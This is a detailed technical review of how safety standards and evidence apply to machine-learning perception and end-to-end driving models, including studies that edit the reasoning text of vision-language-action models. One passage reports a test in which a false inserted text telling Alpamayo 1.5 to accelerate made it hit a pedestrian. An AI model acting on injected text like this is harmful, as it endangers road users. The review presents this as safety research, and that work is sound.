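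ISO has published a method for judging simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026). It assesses how well a virtual test environment performs, how its developers built it, and how a team uses it. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under the new UN Regulation No. 185, which requires evidence from virtual, track and road tests and proof that the test environments are credible. The document is a publicly available specification, like ISO/PAS 8800, although Highways News calls it an international standard. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the document, welcomed it but hopes it will develop further to cover the latest simulation methods.

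## Explainability as safety evidence

Tests on labelled images can show how often a detector is wrong, but not why. For conventional software, ISO 26262 relies on people reading the code to find the causes of errors. In a walk-through, a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step, and in an inspection, reviewers check it against set criteria. Both can reveal faulty logic that no test has triggered. When a test fails, an engineer can trace the error to a line of code, correct it and see what else depends on that line.

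When a trained network misses a pedestrian, developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They usually add similar images and retrain the network, which changes many weights at once and can cause errors elsewhere. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many verification methods become unusable when people cannot read the implementation. They add that readability would help even without a complete specification. People know what pedestrians look like, so a reviewer who could follow a detector's logic would notice if it was bad.

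### Interpretability requirements

Requirement MLMS1 is to use the most interpretable type of model that can do the job. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, for example, each node can stand for something people understand, such as temperature or the type of precipitation. But a decision tree with ten branches is easy to follow while one with thousands of inputs is not, so the type of model does not guarantee readability.

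MLMS1 has little effect on camera-based perception if deep networks are the only models accurate enough for the task. It also gives no rule for weighing accuracy against readability. If a readable detector missed 3% of pedestrians and a deep network missed 1%, an assessor could hardly require the readable one.

The other two requirements, MLFS1 and MLTE1, concern what a trained model has actually learned. Suppose that 95% of the people on the road in a dataset are on zebra crossings, and that a detector has learned to rely on the stripes. It misses 1% of people on crossings and 30% of people elsewhere. On a test set with the same proportions, it misses

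0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 30% = 2.45%

In a district where 40% of people cross elsewhere, it misses 12.6%.

A pedestrian detector that relies on the stripes of a crossing violates MLFS1, which allows only features that are causally related to the output, because the stripes do not cause a person to be there. The detector also passes many tests for the wrong reason, which the analysis under MLTE1 should reveal. Salay and Czarnecki count this as unintended functionality, and unit tests under ISO 26262 are supposed to give confidence that there is none.

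They suggest that a component could meet MLTE1 by explaining its own reasoning in text, but they accept only introspective explanations as a basis for assurance. An introspective explanation describes how the model actually reached its output, whereas a justification is a learned description of how a person might defend that output. A detector trained on human descriptions might report "a person carrying a bag" even if the stripes decided the result, so a team that relies on such reports has to test which kind it is getting.

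### Heat maps and surrogate models

Feature attribution assigns each part of an image a share of the responsibility for the output. The simplest version calculates how much the pedestrian score *s* would change if the brightness of pixel *xᵢ* changed slightly:

∂*s* / ∂*xᵢ*

Colouring the pixels by the size of this value gives a heat map. In the example, bright colours over the stripes would suggest that the detector relies on them.

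LIME, which Salay and Czarnecki recommend for MLFS1, works without access to the network's weights. It hides different patches of the image, records the score each time and fits a simple formula to the results:

*s* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If the weight is 0.6 for the stripes and 0.2 for the person, an expert would conclude that the detector relies too much on the stripes. This conclusion holds only for that image and small changes to it. Hiding patches also produces images that no camera would record, and the detector may react to the grey patches themselves. Even an accurate heat map shows only where the important pixels are, so a bright area around a person's feet could mean that the detector uses the shape of the shoes or the shadow on the road.

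The formula in LIME is a surrogate model, a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. A team can also train a surrogate for the whole network, such as a decision tree that predicts the detector's output. Reviewers can inspect the tree, but their findings apply to the detector only where the two agree. If 1% of the images show pedestrians at night, a tree could disagree with the detector on all of them and still agree on 99% of images overall. The team would have to measure agreement separately for each dangerous condition.

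### Concept analysis

Concept analysis examines the layers inside a network. To find out whether a layer represents legs, for example, a team collects the layer's activations *a*(*x*), the numbers it computes for an image *x*, for images with and without visible legs. It then fits a linear classifier:

*w* · *a*(*x*) + *b* > 0 if a leg is visible

If the classifier works on new images, the layer contains information about legs, but later layers may not use it. To check, the team can shift the activations in the direction *w* and see whether the pedestrian score changes.

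Schwalbe and Schels (2020) connected this method to the automotive standard in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation of Neural Networks*. They proposed assigning human concepts to a network's internal layers and training the network to represent any concept it does not already represent. A team could then treat the parts of the network before and after the concepts as separate modules and formally verify rules that link concepts to outputs. One rule might be that a connected head, torso and pair of legs must lead to the output "pedestrian".

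This would help solve the grounding problem, since labelled examples would define what counts as a leg inside the network. But the concept classifier also makes errors, and the later layers can use information that no concept covers. For example, a team that tested for heads, arms and legs would not discover the detector's reliance on stripes. Schwalbe and Schels demonstrated the analysis only on a minimal example, so it is unclear how well it would work on a production detector.

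### Sanity checks

A heat map that highlights a pedestrian looks convincing because people would look there too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely.

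Simple gradient maps changed when the network's upper layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper maps, still outlined the object. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. An expert using this method to review the stripes example could have seen a neatly outlined person and approved the pedestrian detector.

Passing the check only shows that a map depends on the weights. A more direct way to test whether the detector relies on the stripes would be to remove them from the image, leave the person, and run the detector again. Researchers have recently applied this kind of intervention to models that explain their driving in words.

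### Where driving models get their reasoning text

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images into a driving path and also describe the scene and the planned manoeuvre in text. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue that this transparency matters to engineers who certify software under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, because they can question and audit a model that states its reasons. Both authors work for NVIDIA, which develops such models.

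The way developers produce the training text is a reason for caution about using a model's explanations as safety evidence. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai et al., 2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 samples by giving GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the path a human expert then drove, and asking it to explain the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses stricter labels, each tied to an explicit driving decision and limited to factors that motivated the decision and that the model could have observed at the time. But even these labels explain a recorded drive, so a model that imitates them learns to write justifications unless its own path also depends on what it writes.

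Whether a driving model's path depends on the text it generates varies with the design. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models derive both from the same visual features without making the path depend explicitly on the text.

Song and colleagues trained versions of several models with and without different inputs. Leaving out the reasoning text hardly changed the planning scores, while leaving out the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal reduced them considerably. A version with neither images nor reasoning text matched or outperformed the full model. These models had evidently learned to continue the car's previous motion. The experiment compared separately trained models, so it cannot show whether a particular model's path depends on its reasoning text.

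### Editing the text

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the text that a trained model wrote, feeding it back with the same images, and measuring how far the path moved, minus the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, the study also blanked all the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

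| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 25.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| ORION | 7.4 | 8.0 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing or meaningless text than to text that states a different decision. Rewriting the text to call for the opposite action changed ORION's path no more than paraphrasing it did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 reacted substantially to all three changes of meaning.

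*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Uber, found the same difference between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator. Giving ORION a text that it had written while braking shortened its planned path over the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

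ORION's texts agreed with its acceleration and braking in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, and overall they agreed more often than the Alpamayo models' texts did. ORION's text and path usually matched because both responded to the same images, even though the meaning of the text did not determine the path. An assessor who checked only for agreement would have rated the least informative explanations highest.

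Alpamayo 1.5's planned path changed with the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its planned two-second path by 0.35 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted text about a stopped car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues call this influence strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. They disagree partly about what to compare the effect with. Blanking every camera is a drastic intervention, and the rewritten decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average, a large shift for a manoeuvre such as moving over slightly within a lane. The simulator also differs from the real roads on which NVIDIA trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues expect this difference to have weakened the influence of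 the images, and treat their figures as upper limits.

Their last experiment shows that a faithful text can be dangerous, because if a model's path depends on its text, an error in the text can cause a crash. They placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting a text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle. With its own text, it had always stopped. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. ORION is less exposed to errors in its text, but that text is of little use as an explanation.

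### Comparing the text with the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path ended on the side stated in the unedited text. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. The paths matched in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance.

The Alpamayo figures may be too pessimistic, because a path's endpoint also depends on how the road curves. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 generated text describing a slight move to the left to avoid a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right, but within its lane the car had moved 1.5 metres to the left, consistent with the text. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of about 7 metres apart, which suggests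 larger manoeuvres that a bend is less likely to hide.

Yu and colleagues judged 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, mostly with one annotator per pair. They counted a text as reliable if it was accurate, safe to follow and coherent. Fifty texts failed, 43 of them because the images did not support a statement about the scene. Texts about following another car were reliable more often (40 of 52) than texts about changing lanes (16 of 42). Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path, which left 74 of the 150 pairs with both a reliable text and a matching path. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so this share does not apply to ordinary driving.

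An inaccurate text can still help engineers trace a fault. One text was an instruction to keep distance from a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. If that mistake also influenced the car's path, the text would point engineers to the cause. If it did not, they might collect new training images for the wrong problem. Engineers cannot tell which case applies by checking the text against the scene.

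A mismatch is some evidence that a path is unsafe. Among the reliable texts, seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. Yu and colleagues had language models look for mismatches. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 with data on the car's position in its lane, found 21 of the 26 and wrongly flagged four matching paths. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

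Changes in the text can also be a warning that the path has changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenarios and compared Alpamayo-R1's output with its output for the clean images. Where the text changed, even by one word, the path deviated 5.3 times as much as where it stayed the same. The degraded images could have changed both independently, so this does not show that the text influenced the path. In darkened images, 39% of the texts changed but the average path error rose by only 5 centimetres.

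Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why even perfect agreement would not be enough. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. In the strictest case, the images would influence the path only through the text:

*P*(path | text, images) = *P*(path | text)

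A model's explanations can always agree with the scene and the path even if the model computes the path in a way the explanations don't describe. Agreement is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The stricter condition, that the model compute the path from the explanation alone, is impractical for short explanations, since "keep lane" does not specify how sharply the lane curves.

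Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often became more accurate even where the reasoning text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward for consistency between the scene, the steps of its reasoning and the path. It scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than an existing method that rewards agreement between text and path. The score measures consistency, so a higher score does not prove that the path depends on the text.

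### Whether assurance needs explanation

Salay and Czarnecki argue for explanations because testing can miss problems. When training and test data share the same misleading pattern, as with the stripes, a good test result is weak evidence of how the system will perform on other roads. An explanation could reveal the pattern before the car drives on those roads.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* for assurance based on data. Methods for analysing explicit models do not carry over directly to neural networks, whose assumptions are implicit in their architecture and training data. They do not expect formal safety proofs for such complex systems at this stage, and fine-tuning a network changes its weights, which invalidates earlier proofs. They would test the assumptions with data, correct the system or narrow its use when an assumption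 fails, and keep monitoring it in operation. The safety experts interviewed in Sweden also preferred requirements on training and testing. BMW's risk estimate for its traffic-jam system does not require an explanation of how a network works.

Ullrich and colleagues adopt a definition of safety assurance that requires outputs to be explainable, so they do not reject explanation altogether. The disagreement is about whether a safety argument can succeed without it. In the stripes example it can, if the team tests the detector on enough people who cross away from the stripes. But nobody can test every combination of conditions in an ODD, so the difficulty is knowing that this one matters. The team can get the idea from a heat map, but it still needs the test to find out how often the detector fails.

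This supports the statistical side on what counts as proof, and Salay and Czarnecki on how to look for faults. The experiments with driving models strengthen the statistical side's position, because the researchers had to change the text or the images and measure the result to find out whether an explanation was faithful. Once a team has done that for a particular fault, it has direct evidence about the model's behaviour and no longer depends on the explanation.

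### What an assessor could accept

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to make its own safety argument. In the worked example for the British standards body, developers must look beyond a system's outputs only where reasonably practicable. A team with a network it cannot interpret could therefore focus on the outputs if it justified going no further. Abbaspour and colleagues write that modern standards also require annotations linking observations to driving decisions, but they cite an NVIDIA model rather than a standard.

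An assessor could accept a heat map as a reason to investigate whether the detector needs the stripes to find a person on a crossing. To support the claim that it does not, the team could take 299 images from separate drives in which the detector finds a person on a crossing, remove the stripes and run the detector again. If it still finds everyone, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such detections depend on the stripes. The edited images must look real, and editing tools differ in quality. In a study by Manalu and colleagues, five people rated three object-removal tools, and the average scores ranged from 3.40 to 4.61 out of 5.

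The same method works for driving models. In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had given as its reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the path did not always follow the new explanation. They give examples of these failures but not their frequency, which an assessor would need. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) provides scenes for a related test. It distinguishes objects that cause the car's current behaviour from conspicuous ones that do not affect it, and requires the model to plan a new path when the scene changes.

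MLTE1 is too demanding to apply literally to a test with 30,000 images, because experts would have to determine the reason for every result. A workable version would cover every failure and a random sample of passes, with more samples from dangerous conditions.

The evidence supports a more limited use of reasoning text: a manufacturer could record it for accident investigators or check it against the path, but it should not count as proof of why the car acted. If a safety case relies on the text, the manufacturer should report how often the text is accurate in each part of the ODD and how much changing its meaning alters the path. The manufacturer would need new figures for each version of the model. Alpamayo-R1 and the newer Alpamayo 1.5 share an architecture, yet negating the decision had about six times the effect on Alpamayo 1.5, relative to blanking the cameras. These results do not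 cover Alpamayo 2 Super, another successor that NVIDIA released in August 2026.

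## End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model is trained to map sensor data to a driving path or control commands, without separately engineered components in between. Most of the adaptations described so far assume a smaller component, such as a pedestrian detector that receives camera images and passes bounding boxes to the planning software. A team can write a requirement for that detector, test it on its own and replace it. If a single network turns images into a path, the team has no separate pedestrian output to test against such a requirement.

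Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard defines a software architecture as a hierarchy of components, which lets assessors understand a complex system part by part. Researchers may find groups of neurons in a trained network that act like a lane detector, but this structure emerges during training and may not persist after retraining. Software units identified using the relevant annex of ISO/PAS 8800 would have the same problem. Salay and colleagues added that an end-to-end model sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set. Radlak and colleagues excluded end-to-end learning from their mapping, which treats an ML component as a software module with interfaces to other modules.

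Developers have since moved towards larger models anyway, though they differ in how much of the old structure they keep.

### Designs and their use on public roads

Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish three families of end-to-end driving systems.

| Design | How it works | What a team can test besides the path |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, jointly trained | Parts for perception, prediction and planning remain, but developers train them together | Detected objects, maps, predicted movements |
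| No explicit perception | The network plans a path without producing a full list of objects | Little or nothing |
| Vision-language-action (VLA) | A model pretrained on images and text produces the path | Text, if the model writes any |

A VLA model that reasons and acts in one step has to do both in real time. *Dual-system* designs divide the work between a slow reasoning model and a fast driving model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats these designs as a separate group.

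Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses a jointly trained design with elements of a dual system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model pass embeddings (learned lists of numbers) to each other, but the model also outputs objects and the road layout. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a vision-language model helps with unusual scenes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. This total includes miles driven with earlier designs, because Waymo adopted larger models gradually.

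Wayve (2026), a British company that describes its technology as based on end-to-end AI, began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a human supervising each ride. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Wayve's cars have private hire licences, which legally require a driver. Mercedes-Benz plans to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026).

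Tesla uses an end-to-end system that relies on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In the same week that Wayve launched its robotaxi, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs into service for paying customers in Austin, Texas. The event was closed to the press and public, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Elon Musk hopes to eventually send self-driving software to hundreds of thousands of customers' cars.

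### Hazard analysis without components

The HARA carries over almost unchanged because it rates the vehicle's behaviour, regardless of how engineers build the software. A driverless car that fails to brake for a person on a city-centre crossing still presents an ASIL D hazard. Assigning the resulting requirements to parts of the architecture is harder. A single network that drives the car receives all the driving requirements and inherits the highest ASIL among them. MLIN1 rules out machine learning for tasks that engineers can program, but a team cannot apply it to one task inside a network that performs them all.

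Werling and colleagues cut the number of test encounters about a hundredfold by testing the camera, lidar and radar separately and combining their miss rates. A team cannot do this with a network that merges the three sensors from the start, because the sensors have no separate miss rates. The team has to test the network as a whole.

VLA models add causes for familiar hazards. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that they may hallucinate objects or misinterpret traffic, which could make a car brake for no reason or miss a pedestrian. Some also accept instructions from passengers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a HARA for one such model, SimLingo. It lists five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing,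 then considers what could happen if a function failed in each situation. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse, and the car might obey without checking what is behind it.

A car that refused every instruction would never follow a dangerous one, but it would be useless. The HARA for SimLingo therefore also includes "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction. The analysis covers only simulated driving. It organises the safety argument but does not measure how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction.

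### Dataset requirements for driving behaviour

The label for a pedestrian detector is a box around each person, while the label for a model that learns by imitation is the path a human driver took over the next few seconds. Nobody has to draw this path, so ordinary driving can supply enormous numbers of labels. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

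However, the labels include the driver's mistakes, so a driver who rolls through a stop sign teaches the model to do the same. Label errors are also harder to define than in bounding-box annotation, where disagreement usually means that one annotator is wrong. One good driver may wait behind a cyclist while another overtakes, and neither is necessarily wrong.

Dataset requirements therefore have to describe whole situations and acceptable driving in them. For a pedestrian crossing, with invented figures, they might specify:

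- the situation: a pedestrian steps onto the crossing when the car is 25 to 50 metres away and travelling at 30 to 50 km/h, by day and at night
- the behaviour: the car stops at least 2 metres before the crossing
- recordings to exclude: the driver was speeding or reacted late
- the amount: at least 500 such stops, from 200 different crossings

Abbaspour and colleagues name end-to-end driver assistance as their main use case, but their sample requirements still specify numbers of annotated images and limit how much labelled pedestrians can be occluded. Those requirements suit a modular design that learns from such labels, but are of little use for a model trained only on recorded paths.

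OASISS, a framework that University of Warwick researchers developed with Wayve, comes closer because it checks datasets of driving scenarios. According to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), the framework checks whether the data cover the ODD and the conditions the car is likely to encounter outside it. A car not designed for snow still needs snowy scenarios in its data if it operates in London, where it occasionally snows. The framework then compares how often situations occur in the data and on the road, and lets developers justify any gaps. These checks cover which situations the data include, so a team would still have to judge the quality of the recorded driving.

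A dataset that is representative of real driving can still contain very few examples of the behaviour that matters most. Human drivers rarely have to brake hard for a person directly in front of them, so a model that imitates them has little opportunity to learn to do it.

### Braking for an inserted pedestrian

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this behaviour by inserting computer-rendered pedestrians and stationary cars into real recordings. It placed each object where the front of the recorded car was 0.5 to 2 seconds later, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes must therefore come from the object. The recorded cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, an object two seconds ahead is about 22 metres away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in less than 8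 metres.

The table shows how many percentage points seeing an object two seconds ahead added to the share of safe plans, compared with the model's plans for the original scenes. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which developers build from video-generation models.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
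| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The two Alpamayo models drove in scenes from a different dataset than the other four, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The lowest share of unsafe plans was 62%, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian. The Alpamayo models' reasoning text usually included the pedestrian and an instruction to slow down or stop, but most of the planned paths did not slow the car enough.

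The models reacted less to a stationary car after more training for ordinary driving. ReCogDrive's score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 over three stages of training. At speeds below 20 km/h, seeing a stationary car raised its share of safe plans by 10.4 points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. The part of the model that produces the path also changed between the first two stages, which may explain some of the fall. SimWAM showed the same pattern over two stages.

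Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning offered little help because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. In a trial with 300 dangerous scenes and 32 attempts at each, only 1.3% of the scenes would have reinforced a safe path. They therefore constructed the correct driving themselves. They kept the recorded route but changed the speed so that the car would stop one metre before the object, at a constant deceleration of

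*a* = min(*v*₀² / (2Δ*s*), 8 m/s²)

where *v*₀ is the car's speed and Δ*s* its distance from the stopping point. For a car travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) with 12.5 metres left, this gives 4 m/s². These scenes made up a third of the training data. Another third had the same objects beside the car's path, so that the model would not learn to brake for every inserted object, and the rest were unedited.

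After this short training, the average gain in safe plans over all distances rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the NAVSIM score fell from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also reacted to animals, which it had not seen in this training. The researchers also tested it on unedited images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed reported to the model. The share of safe plans in this test was 6.8% before the training and 54.2% after it. Almost half the plans were still unsafe, although in some scenes the car was too close to stop.

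The experiment is a good model for a behavioural dataset requirement because it specifies a situation, the correct response, counterexamples and a test. However, it covers only a close obstacle in the car's path and evaluates a single plan for each scene. A real car replans many times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer to the obstacle.

### Intermediate outputs, safety layers and simulation

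A team can test intermediate outputs, such as Waymo's list of objects, against labels as it would test a separate detector. But the path also depends on the embeddings, so a correct list does not guarantee a safe path. For example, Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, which suggests that the rest of the model already registered the obstacle. A test of that earlier part might therefore have found nothing wrong.

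Another remedy is a separate layer that checks the path. Salay and colleagues had suggested limiting an ML component to a "safety envelope" of behaviours known to be safe. Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so it is not purely rule-based. It still restores a component with its own requirement, such as rejecting any path that leads to a collision with a known object.

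Waymo's validation layer can stop a dangerous path only if it has correct information about the surroundings. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the company's 2025 description says that the main model also generates signals for validating the path. If the layer relied on those signals to locate pedestrians, the model and the layer could both miss the same person. Neither of Waymo's articles states how often the layer stops a dangerous path or fails to.

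NVIDIA uses a different arrangement for Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that developers compress to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car. According to Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored conference report, a conventional system and a reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them. The conventional system keeps its components and their tests, but the car's safety then depends on the arbitration layer choosing correctly.

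In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings respond to each of the model's actions, so developers can see whether it recovers from its errors. Recorded data is less suited to this test because the other cars in a replay move as they originally did, whatever the model does. Small errors can also build up, and a model that drifts towards the kerb soon encounters views that a careful human driver never recorded.

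Waymo uses a second AI system, the Critic, to find bad driving in its simulations and on the road. The company warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Some of this risk remains because Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that foundation model represented wheelchair users poorly, the simulator might rarely generate them and the Critic might miss a driving mistake involving one. Tests on independently collected recordings would help reveal such a shared weakness.

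### Average driving and rare hazards

Developers argue that dividing the software into components makes a car drive worse. The planning software can use a bounding box to locate a pedestrian, but not to detect that the person is looking at a phone. Abbaspour and colleagues note that training the components jointly reduces this loss of information and the errors that accumulate from one component to the next. Waymo found its many specialised modules impossible to maintain at scale. Larger models may also handle situations that nobody thought to specify. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where its vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

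Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is evidence that a jointly trained model can be safe when combined with several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and a validation layer, but it does not show that a model would be as safe without them.

Safety engineers need evidence about each hazard, and good average performance can conceal a rare hazard. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 200 million miles amount to 10 million hours of driving, only a thirtieth of the hours without a death that a manufacturer would need to verify the budget in the earlier example. ReCogDrive's results show the problem more directly, since its reactions to obstacles weakened as its average score improved.

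Srikanth Thirumalai, who oversees Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. He gave no figures, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company because of its head start. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, partly agrees with Thirumalai. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he says that developers cannot simply add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that is both end-to-end and functionally safe, with a safety case based on the car's behaviour.

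The two companies therefore disagree more about which safeguards and testable parts to keep around large models than about whether to use them. Existing standards do not settle this. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025), a joint study by the University of Warwick and Wayve, says it is difficult to justify an end-to-end system by compliance with standards alone, because there is a lack of validated standards and guidance for this technology.

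## The safety case and approval for release

Where no validated standard covers a design, the manufacturer must make its own argument that the car is safe enough. It does this in a safety case, which connects the hazard analysis, dataset requirements, test results and monitoring plans. An assessor should be able to trace each hazard to the evidence that the car handles it.

### The parts of the argument

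A safety case starts with a claim about the vehicle. Developers break this claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each of them directly. They often draw the result as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). For the detector that had learned from too few pedestrians at night, the argument might look like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk of hitting a pedestrian on a crossing at night is acceptably low | The claims below |
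| Context | The ODD, the ASIL D rating and the risk budget | Item definition and HARA |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the data, the detector, the whole car and its use after release | A reason why these four are enough |
| Claim about the data | They contain enough correctly labelled pedestrians at night | Counts by drive, audit of labels |
| Claim about the detector | It misses no more pedestrians at night than the budget allows | Tests on night drives that no developer has seen |
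| Claim about the car | It stops in time even if the detector misses some frames | Track tests and simulation |
| Claim about use | The manufacturer will notice if the miss rate rises | Monitoring plan |
| Remaining doubt | The test drives included few unlit crossings | A limit on where the car may drive, or a reason to accept the risk |

The assessor has to check the strategy as well as the evidence. Each of the four narrower claims could be true and the main claim still false, for instance because nobody considered rain at night. GSN is of limited help here because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it shows how an argument is structured but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. Teams also sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

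### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, to publish a complete safety case for its trained component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents that safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its ODD is deliberately small: a country road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed all 34 documents and other results that AMLAS prescribes.

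When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then accepts or rejects the detection, and if it accepts, the car brakes.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person could die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something harmless, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The safety cage exists mainly to prevent the second hazard. Its core is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar objects poorly, so the cage rejects any detection with a large reconstruction error and keeps rejecting that object afterwards.

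The team generated 4,928 scenarios using eight human figures and another 100 using simple shapes such as cones. Each figure appeared in only one dataset, so the verification data showed three people on whom the detector had not been trained: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
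|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row is stricter than it needs to be, because the percentages also include images without a pedestrian. The detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians when run without the cage and 98.0% when run with it.

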